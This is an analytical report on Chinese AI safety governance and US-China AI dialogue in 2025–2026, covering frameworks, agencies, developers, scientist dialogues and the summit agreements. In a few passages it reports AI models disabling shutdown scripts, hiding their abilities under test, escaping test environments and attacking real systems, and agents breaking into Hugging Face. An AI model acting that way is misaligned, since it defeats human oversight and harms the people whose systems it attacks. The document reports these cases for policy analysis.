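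Framework 2.0 also proposed remedies. Sheehan and Singer (2025) explain in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that its drafters want humans to keep the final decision at critical stages, with "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The drafters worry that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, and they want developers to leave sensitive material on those subjects out of the training data. That would be a real restriction, and a developer could adopt it without a treaty. But the framework covers nearly 30 risks and doesn't make clear which ones the party would prioritize.

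Framework 3.0 describes loss of control more as something that has begun to happen than as a future scenario. Citing industry reports, it describes models that disabled a shutdown script to keep working, models that hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and models that broke out of a test environment and attacked real systems to improve their scores. It also says that AI is beginning to improve itself in an accelerating loop, and that people should watch whether the loop's speed and direction escape human control. It calls for research into international norms on catastrophic risk. American safety researchers raise the same concerns in much the same detail.

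But the drafters also call innovation and development the "first priority," and say nothing in their principles about slowing down. They recommend regulatory "sandboxes," in which companies can try new products and make mistakes under supervision.

Companies don't have to follow the framework. But regulators can use it to judge them, says Wen Yuheng, a law scholar in Beijing, in an interview in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese officials to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than American officials would. Within four months of the first framework's release, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. The standards that officials had put into effect by October 2025 covered labels for AI-generated content, but not the catastrophic risks that were also in that framework.

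### What companies must actually do

Sheehan and Singer find that China has made binding AI rules mainly to control politically sensitive content, and secondarily to address privacy, discrimination and jobs. Lee says that a Chinese developer worries most about breaking those rules, because a violation can put its future business at risk, and much less about a threshold for some future capability.

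The amended Cybersecurity Law has more legal force than anything else in the table, but little of that force applies to AI. Its new clause promises support for AI research and infrastructure, better ethics rules, and better risk monitoring. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* finds that the clause adds no binding duties. Concordia AI is a Beijing-based organization that promotes AI safety, so it has no reason to play down what the government has done.

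China's emergency planning has a similar gap. By including AI in the national emergency plan, the party told officials to prepare for AI disasters as they do for floods and epidemics. But TC260's guide to responding to AI emergencies barely touched on the risks of frontier models, according to the same issue of Concordia AI's newsletter.

Beijing can act firmly when a harm is familiar. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a binding rule on AI companions that addresses social harm but not catastrophic risk. It also describes a 90-page TC260 report on AI agents. That report mostly covers practical problems, such as leaked data and agents that use tools without permission, but it also proposes limits on agents' autonomy and ways for people to intervene.

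Ordinary regulation of AI agents may also help with catastrophic risk. The guidelines of May 2026 call for developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. They list "operational loss of control" as a risk and call for users to keep the final decision. The ability to notice and stop an agent that ignores its user's instructions while booking a hotel would also be useful against a more dangerous one. The TC260 report proposes eight standards, six of them for the next year or two. Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026) reports that more than 350 people from over 200 organizations met in May 2026 to discuss 16 proposed national standards on AI safety.

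Chinese officials have also announced plans for a law that would cover AI from development to use. Until now the CAC has preferred to steer companies through its yearly frameworks rather than through new binding law, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing in the DigiChina collection, expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what companies can release. If the law required tests for dangerous capabilities and let regulators block a model that failed, it would be much better evidence of concern than all three frameworks together.

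In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology that generates malware, and restrictions on exporting AI tools that find software vulnerabilities, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). This is the costliest official step so far, since Chinese companies would lose some foreign business, but it is still a draft. The controls would stop the technology from leaving China without limiting its development there, so a government that only wanted to keep an advantage might propose the same thing.

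### Who decides

Xi and the Politburo set the direction, and every agency ultimately answers to them. Lee sorts the agencies below them into those that mainly want control and those that mainly want speed, but admits that the two groups overlap.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, a party organ, favors control. It oversees content rules, registers algorithms and assesses the security of AI services. The National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology favor speed because they must carry out the "AI Plus" program. The science ministry helped issue trial rules for ethics reviews of research and comes closest to being the government's frontier safety agency. But Lee thinks the people who work on frontier risks have far less power than the security and industrial agencies.

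The Ministry of State Security handles foreign espionage and political policing at home. Its minister, Chen Yixin, published an essay in September 2026 that sorted AI risks into six categories. He began with hostile forces using fake audio and video to turn the public against the party, and warned that a convincing fake of a senior leader could set off unrest. He also wrote that American models such as Claude Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure. He called for stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and more domestic technology, but not for slower development. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* describes the ministry's "Safe Lobster Farming Manual," a popular guide to the risks of OpenClaw, an agent program. The manual warned, among other things, that OpenClaw could spread misinformation.

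The security services' think tanks can sound more alarmed. In May 2026 the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, which is linked to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay warning that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial crises, according to Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

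The armed forces' views are the hardest to determine. Lee finds little sign in the military's public doctrine that anyone wants restraint. The 2019 defense white paper made "intelligentization," the use of AI throughout the military, a formal goal. At the United Nations, by contrast, Chinese diplomats have urged governments to be cautious about military AI.

The foreign ministry speaks for China on AI abroad, but the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates AI companies. The CAC's main job is overseeing information. The foreign-policy officials Beijing sent to the 2024 talks in Geneva could explain China's position, but probably not how a Chinese regulator would test a model. An agreement on frontier models would need support from the CAC and the industry ministry, as well as a decision by China's top leaders.

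### What Chinese developers do

In 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed institute, worked with Concordia AI to develop the most detailed Chinese plan for dealing with dangerous models. The plan sets "yellow lines" as early warnings, and a model that crosses one needs stronger safeguards and a controlled release. "Red lines" mark intolerable danger, and a developer whose model crosses one should suspend work on it or keep it out of use. In its first round of tests, the laboratory found that recent models had crossed some yellow lines but no red ones.

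More recent tests are less comforting. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse of frontier models were improving but protection against loss of control was stagnating. By August Concordia's risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Another Shanghai group, with ties to Fudan University, tested five leading open-weight models and found early signs of the abilities a model would need to escape human control. Beijing does not usually let researchers publicize dangers that it wants people to ignore, so the fact that this work is legal and public is some evidence that officials take the risks seriously.

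China has had a community of AI safety researchers for years. Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 technical papers a month on frontier safety over the previous six months, and identified 11 research groups that had written many of them. The research included ways to remove dangerous knowledge from a model and to test it for signs of seeking power.

Chinese companies have been slower. Zhipu was the only Chinese developer among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. Others later joined a domestic pledge. DeepSeek reportedly tested its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a Bloomberg column on Chinese developers, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026. Only 3.6% of them, or about 31, came with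 a safety report from the developer.

Thorbecke thinks this is changing. In the autumn of 2026 Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of frontier risks, which no major Chinese AI company had done before. DeepSeek hired outsiders to test whether V4 Pro could escape human control. Alibaba kept its most powerful model closed, and Zhipu reviewed the security of GLM-5.3 before publishing its weights in stages.

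Some of these steps require more sacrifice than others. A report takes staff time but may attract customers. Alibaba gave up some users by keeping its model closed, but a closed model earns more money, so safety may not have been the main reason.

Moonshot's case is the most revealing. In October it said it had removed cyber-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, while keeping general coding skills, because it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability." This is a real restraint for a company that competes on performance, but a narrow one, because it allows Moonshot to publish a model that hacks as well as the best existing ones. Britain's AI Security Institute later found that the model did about as well as Claude Mythos 5 on simulated networks.

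### The case for doubt

Skeptics can point to Chinese experts' own priorities. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank accepts that loss of control is possible but ranks it as a medium-to-low priority, because it seems unlikely in the near term. The same think tank found that most of the coding models it tested lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. Asia Society finds that Chinese labs tend to treat safety as compliance, and regulators' requirements mostly concern content. A company that passes every required test may therefore know little about whether its model could help build a weapon.

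China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the party wants AI as a source of national strength and puts its own political goals first, which limits what any Chinese scientist or company can promise. It also argues that some of what Beijing calls safety, such as a model reliably censoring its users, is unsafe by the standards of freer societies.

Talk of human control also serves China's diplomacy by making it look responsible to countries that might buy its technology or join its new AI organization. The government published official English translations of its first two frameworks, and the third came out ten days before Xi met Trump in Washington. China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan contained detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* found it unclear how anyone would carry them out.

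Sheehan and Singer considered this objection to Framework 2.0 and concluded that its main audience was Chinese. The CAC released it during China's annual cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later, where China presented a different initiative. Chinese standards writers also used the first version. The timing of the third version was routine, since TC260 has published a framework every September whether or not a summit was coming. The framework also tells Chinese agencies which standards to write next, which would be unnecessary if it were meant only for show.

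China's support for open-weight models is harder to reconcile with the view that Beijing takes these risks seriously. Framework 3.0 itself says that users can remove an open model's safety mechanisms and that nobody can repair every copy. Yet Xi again encouraged open source in July 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Chinese labs were tuning open-weight models to be better at cyber tasks while some American labs slowed their releases. One of those models was GLM-5.3, the model that Zhipu released in stages after a security review. Zhipu says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

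Zhipu presents this as help for defenders, and one incident supports its argument. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped their controls and broke into Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's investigators used an earlier Zhipu model, GLM-5.2, because the more restricted American models were less useful for the work. But attackers can use the same model, and no government can take it back from them.

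Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that Beijing has not yet decided how to balance openness and security. Xi praised openness and called for *anquan* and controllability in the same speech, and Chinese leaders habitually insist on both development and security even when the two conflict. The October export controls and Moonshot's restraint point toward tighter limits, though Concordia AI does not expect the controls to end open-weight releases. If Beijing stopped a leading company from publishing a model because of its capabilities, the skeptics' case would be much weaker.

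### Would Washington pass the same test?

American leaders have, if anything, been less consistent than Chinese leaders in what they say about these risks. Trump has worried aloud about superintelligence, but according to Lee he also called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy." Before the September summit he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is." Xi put loss of control at the center of a major speech on AI in July, which no recent American president has done.

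The two countries' planning documents are roughly equal on grave risks. Sheehan and Singer compare China's Framework 2.0 to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in 2023, and the Trump administration's Action Plan provides for tests of frontier models. The United States is somewhat ahead on binding rules on catastrophic risk because of state laws. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish plans for catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. Chinese developers face far more regulation overall, but less on catastrophic risk.

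Washington has a better record than Beijing of taking costly action on AI risks. In June 2026, OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, citing a government request, and Anthropic restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after the government intervened, according to Expert Insights' *New Chinese Open-Weight AI Model On Par With Mythos*. These restrictions kept paying customers from using finished products. A month earlier, Bessent had said that officials were consulting companies about when to release their models, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

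But they were about hacking, which any government would fear for ordinary security reasons. Neither government has yet given up much solely because AI might escape human control. A Chinese official who applied the same test to the United States might reasonably conclude that the Americans aren't serious either, since they publish more safety research than China and occasionally delay a model, but keep building stronger ones as fast as they can.

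### Whose problem is it?

Fear of American models may have done more to change minds in Beijing than any argument about extinction. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society says that Chinese officials first dismissed Claude Mythos as American hype or an excuse to restrict Chinese access, but later began to worry that American companies would build powerful hacking tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This worry gives Beijing a selfish and therefore more believable reason to want rules on cyberattacks and a way to communicate in a crisis. But it doesn't give Beijing a reason to slow its own labs, and perhaps gives it a reason to speed them up.

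Chan (2026), in *How China became climate-pilled*, sees China's shift on climate change as a precedent for a deeper change on AI. He dates the point when China began to take climate change seriously to the late 2000s, and argues that AI safety, too, must become a Chinese priority instead of a foreign demand. His best evidence that the concern about climate is real is that Beijing is working hard to move away from coal. China has plenty of coal, so a government that cared only about energy security would keep burning it. Nothing in China's AI policy is yet such strong evidence of real concern. The equivalent would be for Beijing to hold back a model that Chinese factories and ministries wanted, that posed no political threat to the party, and that American companies were already selling.

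## Who in China discusses AI safety with foreigners, and to what effect?

AI safety can become a Chinese priority only if people in China argue for it. A small group of scientists, former diplomats and scholars has done so for years, while meeting regularly with Americans and Europeans. They have helped bring foreign ideas into Chinese institutions, but there is little sign that they have persuaded the Chinese government to give anything up.

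### A safety institute that doesn't test models

Britain and the United States announced government AI safety institutes in November 2023, partly to test frontier models. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), debuted in February 2025 alongside an AI summit in Paris. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as a coalition of existing bodies. Members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research institutes under the industry ministry.

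In mid-2025 CnAISDA appeared to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had £50 million a year and more than 100 employees. CnAISDA's website seemed to exist only in English. Safety comes before development in its English name but after it in its Chinese name.

CnAISDA's main job is to represent China abroad. The other institutes had formed an international network without China, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) interprets the launch as an attempt to be included in international discussions. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that CnAISDA had government support. Singer and colleagues find this claim credible but could not establish which ministry provided the support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* acknowledges that CnAISDA includes leading experts but sees obstacles to their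 gaining influence.

### How close are these people to power?

Xue Lan of Tsinghua has some of the best-documented links to the government. He is an outside adviser to the State Council and chaired a science ministry advisory body that in 2021 published ethical norms requiring that AI always stay under human control. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sits on a national AI governance committee and runs a safety institute for the city of Beijing. Fu Ying has left her ministry post, but she leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), which conducts much of the dialogue with American think tanks.

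Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, received a public letter from Xi praising his scientific work. The letter shows that Xi respects him, but not that Xi listens to him about safety. Yao gives the same warning about AI in China as he does abroad. At a Shanghai conference in 2024, he said that if people did nothing about AI, "we are going to be eliminated." Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of Baidu who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, has stronger ties to business than Yao.

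The Shanghai AI Laboratory tests models itself, so it can offer officials data as well as opinions. It is harder to tell how much access to officials Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance has. Before the May 2026 summit, its scholars published *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), which relied on the *Wall Street Journal* and Reuters for what the governments planned to discuss. This suggests the scholars were somewhat removed from the negotiators, though insiders might also have cited only public reports. Concordia AI's influence seems to come mainly from bringing people together and publishing risk data. Its 2026 forum in Shanghai featured Xue, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai laboratory.

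Access of this kind may matter more in China than in Washington. Singer and colleagues say that Chinese academics are often a main route by which policy ideas reach the leadership. But university presidents are generally party officials, so research also tends to follow national priorities.

### Five statements by scientists

Yao, Zhang, Bengio and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety (IDAIS) in 2023. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit, organizes the series. Every meeting has produced a signed statement. The table draws on IDAIS for the first four meetings and on Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) for the fifth.

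| Meeting | What the participants agreed |
|---|---|
| Near Oxford, October 31, 2023 | Coordinated global action on safety research and governance is "critical" |
| Beijing, March 10–11, 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself autonomously, seeks power, deceives its creators, or enables cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction |
| Venice, September 5–8, 2024 | AI safety is a "global public good"; states need emergency agreements and ways to verify safety claims |
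| Shanghai, July 22–25, 2025 | Some systems already show the ability and tendency to undermine human control; red lines should be verifiable |
| London, April 17–19, 2026 | States should jointly prevent AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse, with a particular responsibility on the United States and China |

The signatories include people who build AI and people who regulate it. Zhipu's chief executive and ByteDance's head of research signed in Beijing. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed in Venice and Shanghai. Two experts from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), an industry ministry research institute, also signed in Shanghai.

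Later statements build on earlier ones. The Venice text, which appears in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, proposes that developers show their own governments that a system won't cross red lines such as those in the earlier Beijing statement.

The London meeting began ten days after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, and it dealt mostly with human attackers. The signatories expected that within a year, people with minimal resources would have some of a state's hacking abilities. They wanted governments and developers to agree, in a legal compact, on levels of hacking ability that would trigger tests and delay a model's release.

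They considered such delays especially important for open-weight models. Yao and Zhang therefore signed a text that would heavily burden Chinese developers. Their signatures are better evidence of conviction than support for a general call for cooperation would be. In February 2025, by contrast, Fu Ying had defended open models against Bengio's warnings, arguing that openness makes problems easier to find.

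According to IDAIS, which organized the Beijing meeting, the scientists later presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm." IDAIS doesn't name the officials. The Shanghai participants also met senior officials. IDAIS mentions no similar session with serving American officials at any of the first four meetings, so Chinese officials may have been more receptive to the talks than American ones.

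### Fourteen rounds with Brookings

The dialogue between CISS and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, focuses on AI in national security. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) records 14 rounds since October 2019 and three reports on terminology. According to Brookings, the two teams wanted to learn how each country decides to use AI in security systems and whether they could agree on limits.

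Scholars and former officials do most of the talking. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, were among the speakers at a public Brookings event in January 2025 (Brookings, 2025). The shared glossary appeared in August 2024. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua fellow, told China Daily that comparing definitions let the two sides "map out" where their views of risk diverge.

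R. David Edelman, an American participant and former official, says in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) that unofficial experts can spend 100 hours on a problem that an official has no time to study, and that both governments can disown whatever the experts propose. His colleague Ryan Hass says that some rounds seem to achieve nothing but are followed by sudden progress. That may be true, but it makes the dialogue hard to judge, because participants can always describe a year without results as preparation.

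### Did any of this become policy?

CnAISDA is the clearest case of an idea reaching China from abroad. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists responded to Max Tegmark, an American AI researcher, by welcoming the idea of a national safety institute. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai then seemed to compete for the role. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations about a national network, and CnAISDA launched in February 2025.

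CnAISDA's founders call it China's version of an AI safety institute, which is strong evidence of foreign influence. But governments deserve much of the credit. Britain and the United States announced the first such institutes at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit, to which Britain had invited China. China also adopted the diplomatic role of an institute but not its testing role.

Company pledges followed a similar path. After developers made safety commitments in Seoul in May 2024, a Chinese industry alliance under the industry ministry's guidance drew up its own version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The effect of the scientists' meetings is less clear. Zhipu's chief executive signed the IDAIS red lines in March 2024, and two months later Zhipu was the only Chinese company to join the original Seoul commitments. But Zhipu may have cared more about safety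 from the start, and ByteDance did not join even though its head of research had signed the same red lines.

The influence on official language is more doubtful. China's first AI safety framework came out six months after IDAIS-Beijing and mentioned AI that copies itself and competes for control, which resembles the red lines, but its drafters could have found the same ideas in published research. In April 2025, two months after CnAISDA had asked for early-warning thresholds, Xi called for systems of risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues think the group may have influenced him. But the party had already put AI into its national emergency plan that February, so the idea was probably circulating among officials anyway.

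Tech Policy Press says the Brookings–Tsinghua talks helped lay the groundwork for the official meeting in Geneva in 2024. If so, they didn't prepare it well. Hass calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides arrived with different expectations of the agenda, even though participants in the talks had spent years comparing definitions. The November statement on human control of nuclear weapons fits the dialogue's subject. Sun Chenghao of CISS discusses that statement in the Tsinghua report but doesn't claim credit for it.

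The channel for AI incidents that the two governments were discussing in September 2026 is another possible success. Just before the May summit, Xiao called for a way to communicate about such incidents. On September 3 she proposed emergency contact points between agencies. Later that month, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the governments were discussing a notification system. However, Reuters had reported before the May summit that Trump's own team wanted a channel to avoid accidental conflict. The scholars may have helped with the design, but they probably weren't the reason the governments pursued it.

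In all these cases, Beijing adopted something that cost it little. None involved a limit on training or on releasing a model.

### Testing together, or side by side

There is little joint technical work on evaluation, and the best example involves a third country, Singapore, which has worked with BAAI on red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). Chinese experts have also contributed to the International AI Safety Report that Bengio leads. For the 2025 edition, Zeng sat on the advisory panel, Zhang was a senior adviser and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI was one of the writers. The report gives experts in both countries a common account of the evidence, but it doesn't require them to run tests together.

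Chinese and foreign researchers mostly do their other work separately. In July 2026 CnAISDA held a closed meeting in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from the United States and Britain. According to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), Yao presented his team's work on automated evaluation, and a researcher from the Shanghai AI Laboratory presented a scale for rating how mature an organization's safety work is. The organizers don't mention any joint test.

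Common testing methods would help because two laboratories can get different results from the same model, as the American testing center CAISI and DeepSeek did with V4 Pro. If American and Chinese testers ran identical tests on an open-weight model, they could find out how much of such a difference came from their methods. They wouldn't have to share any secret model, because both could download the same weights.

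In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests harder subjects for dialogue, including how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects a test and how to build a test environment it can't escape.

### Obstacles, objections and replies

Travel is the most basic obstacle. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that Chinese and American researchers have fewer and fewer chances to meet. She wants them to be able to meet without fearing that it will make later travel harder or cause political trouble for their employers, and she proposes meeting online or in third countries. But meeting in a third country may mean less contact with Chinese officials. The scientists met officials after their sessions in Beijing and Shanghai, while Tsinghua's accounts of the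 London meeting mention no such contact.

American research-security rules are another barrier. BAAI is on the Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed organizations, and members of Congress have proposed limits on joint AI research with China. Supporters of these rules fear that technical cooperation could improve Chinese systems with military uses. Discussing published test methods carries less of that risk than sharing code or data. British or Singaporean institutes can sometimes work with Chinese groups when Americans can't.

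Chinese experts also can't examine some of the American models that worry them most. MacCarthy and Schonander report that Anthropic refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. By July 2026, its program giving defenders access to the model had grown to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. The US government had also restricted the later Mythos 5 to approved American users. Americans, by contrast, can download and test most leading Chinese models. MacCarthy and Schonander propose leaving access off the agenda and exchanging test methods instead. That is realistic, but Chinese experts would then have to take American results partly on trust.

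A frank conversation could also teach the other side how to build more dangerous systems, or reveal how capable one's own systems are. IAPS recommends topics that are unlikely to do either. But former American officials in Chow (2026), *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, value the talks for what they reveal about China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese security officials who read that would have good reason to tell participants to say less.

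American hawks argue that China uses dialogue to buy time or to look responsible. Singer and colleagues partly agree, since they think Beijing backed CnAISDA mostly to take part in global discussions. But they also believe CnAISDA's experts are sincerely worried about AI safety, and a body the government supports for prestige can still give them a platform.

Chinese participants can't speak as freely as Americans, and Xiao directs many of the criticisms in her essays at Washington. But in September she also wrote that Beijing had not publicly set out a clear agenda for the official talks, which a pure propagandist would be unlikely to point out.

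The hardest problem is that companies and universities understand frontier models best, but only governments can make policy or manage a crisis. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap." Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks official talks matter even if they begin modestly, because approval from China's leaders lets others engage.

### Openings at the end of 2026

The official dialogue agreed in September gives unofficial groups somewhere to send their ideas. CISS and Brookings are well placed to work on incident reports, since they have already compared their terminology and Xiao has proposed contact points. Sun also wants unofficial talks to consider which strategic weapons besides nuclear ones should remain under human control.

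CnAISDA and CAICT are the natural contacts for evaluation standards. Experts from both met the Safe AI Forum at Tsinghua in March 2026, according to Tsinghua I-AIIG's *Safe AI Forum Visits I-AIIG* (2026). CAISI would be the obvious American partner because it already tests Chinese models, but BAAI is on the US Entity List, which would complicate work with the whole CnAISDA network. Singapore could be an easier host. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* covers system evaluations, loss-of-control assessment and secure testing facilities.

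The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI can contribute most to tests for loss of control, because both already assess frontier models. Yao's college at Tsinghua can continue the London work on cyberattacks and biological misuse through IDAIS. Discussions at Fudan could focus on verification, which a Safe AI Forum researcher discussed in a March interview with the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026). He recommended closer links between research institutes and national laboratories, which would bring in people with both technical knowledge and contacts in government.

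Chips are discussed in a separate channel. In October 2025 the China-U.S. Green Fund and its American partner, the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, brought former officials, scholars and industry experts to Beijing for the eighth round of their talks on the digital economy, with semiconductors on the agenda. The participants agreed on a text, the *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025). They could discuss what China might want in return for restraint without drawing the safety experts into a dispute over export controls.

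## What have the two governments agreed so far?

The American and Chinese governments have agreed to keep talking about AI, to warn each other of serious AI incidents, and to leave the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans. They have not agreed to limit or slow AI development. Most of these commitments date from 2026, when Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. The commitments are short, and neither government has publicly explained how the warnings would work.

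### A promise, then a bad meeting

At a summit in California in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. Officials took six months to arrange the first meeting, in Geneva in May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and later at Anthropic, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American technical experts. The subject was military AI, but MacCarthy and Schonander say the conversation with China's political and foreign-policy officials drifted into politics and trade.

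They blame the mismatch between the delegations, and want both countries to send senior officials together with real technical experts next time. Their account is American, and a Chinese diplomat might answer that the military use of AI is a political subject that engineers have no authority to settle. Either way, the two governments met without agreeing on the purpose of the meeting, and they did not hold a second round.

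### One sentence about nuclear weapons

In November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi declared that humans, rather than AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. MacCarthy and Schonander do not count this as a formal agreement, since the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it.

The sentence also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the information that leads to it. A president could keep full control of the launch order and still rely on an AI system that wrongly reports incoming missiles. The leaders did not set up any way to check each other's command systems.

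Even so, the statement was the only joint AI commitment the two leaders made before 2026, apart from the promise to talk. Each government can cite it if the other's generals propose automating a launch.

### Beijing, May 2026

The two governments discussed AI again when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC during the summit that the delegations were discussing "guardrails" and would set up a protocol to keep the most powerful models away from hostile nonstate actors (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He also said he did not want to stifle innovation.

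The official documents contain less. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm goods, and the renewed listings of more than 400 American beef facilities, but does not mention AI. Two days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he speaks of promoting AI's development and improving its governance, but does not mention a protocol or nonstate actors. So both governments said publicly that they would talk, but only the American side named a specific danger to discuss.

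They also gave opposite explanations of why the other side wanted to talk. Bessent said Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. By July, Chinese state media and commentators were saying that Washington had asked for talks because it feared China was getting the upper hand, according to Asia Times (2026). Each government can use its account to tell its public that it negotiates from strength, but neither account gives it a reason to make the first concession.

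AI safety was a minor item at the summit, which was mostly about other issues. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments on the summit, the sociologist Junmin Wang counts two new institutions, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, among its important but less noticed achievements, because they might prevent either side from wrecking the truce with a surprise move. The industry analyst Paul Triolo was less impressed, because he thought the summit's central purpose was to reaffirm an earlier pledge against major escalation over chips and rare earths, and that this did not seem to have happened.

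The governments then had to choose who would represent them in the talks. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumor that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's highest body. He would have brought authority but no technical knowledge, which could have repeated the problem of the Geneva talks with a more senior official. Trump had signed an executive order setting up a framework for AI companies to work with the government on the risks of their models, which gave American officials a policy of their own to describe.

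### New York, September 20

The officials already negotiating over trade eventually took up AI. On September 20, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Washington, Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer held talks with Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Sedensky (2026) reported that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security. Bessent said that the world's top two AI powers needed to move "from opaque to more transparency."

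The Chinese account was far shorter. After three paragraphs on economic matters, China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) adds a single sentence saying that the teams also held dialogues on AI. The next day, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) noted that Beijing had not yet replied to Bessent's public proposal. It also reported that the talks left out export controls on chips.

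Leaving chip controls out probably helped. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended this in July, arguing that neither side should trade chips for safety measures. An alert system is useful to both countries whatever they think of chip controls, so they did not have to settle that dispute first. But leaving the controls out also meant that the American side did not offer what China was most likely to want in return for any larger restraint.

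### Washington: one agreement, two texts

During his state visit from September 23 to 25, Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their AI dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI," a goal close to the one Bessent had described in May. Xi also said that AI must develop under human control, while Trump had repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

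The White House published a fact sheet on the results late on September 25, and the Chinese government published its own statement the next day. The comparison below uses the passages quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the dialogue | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
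| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

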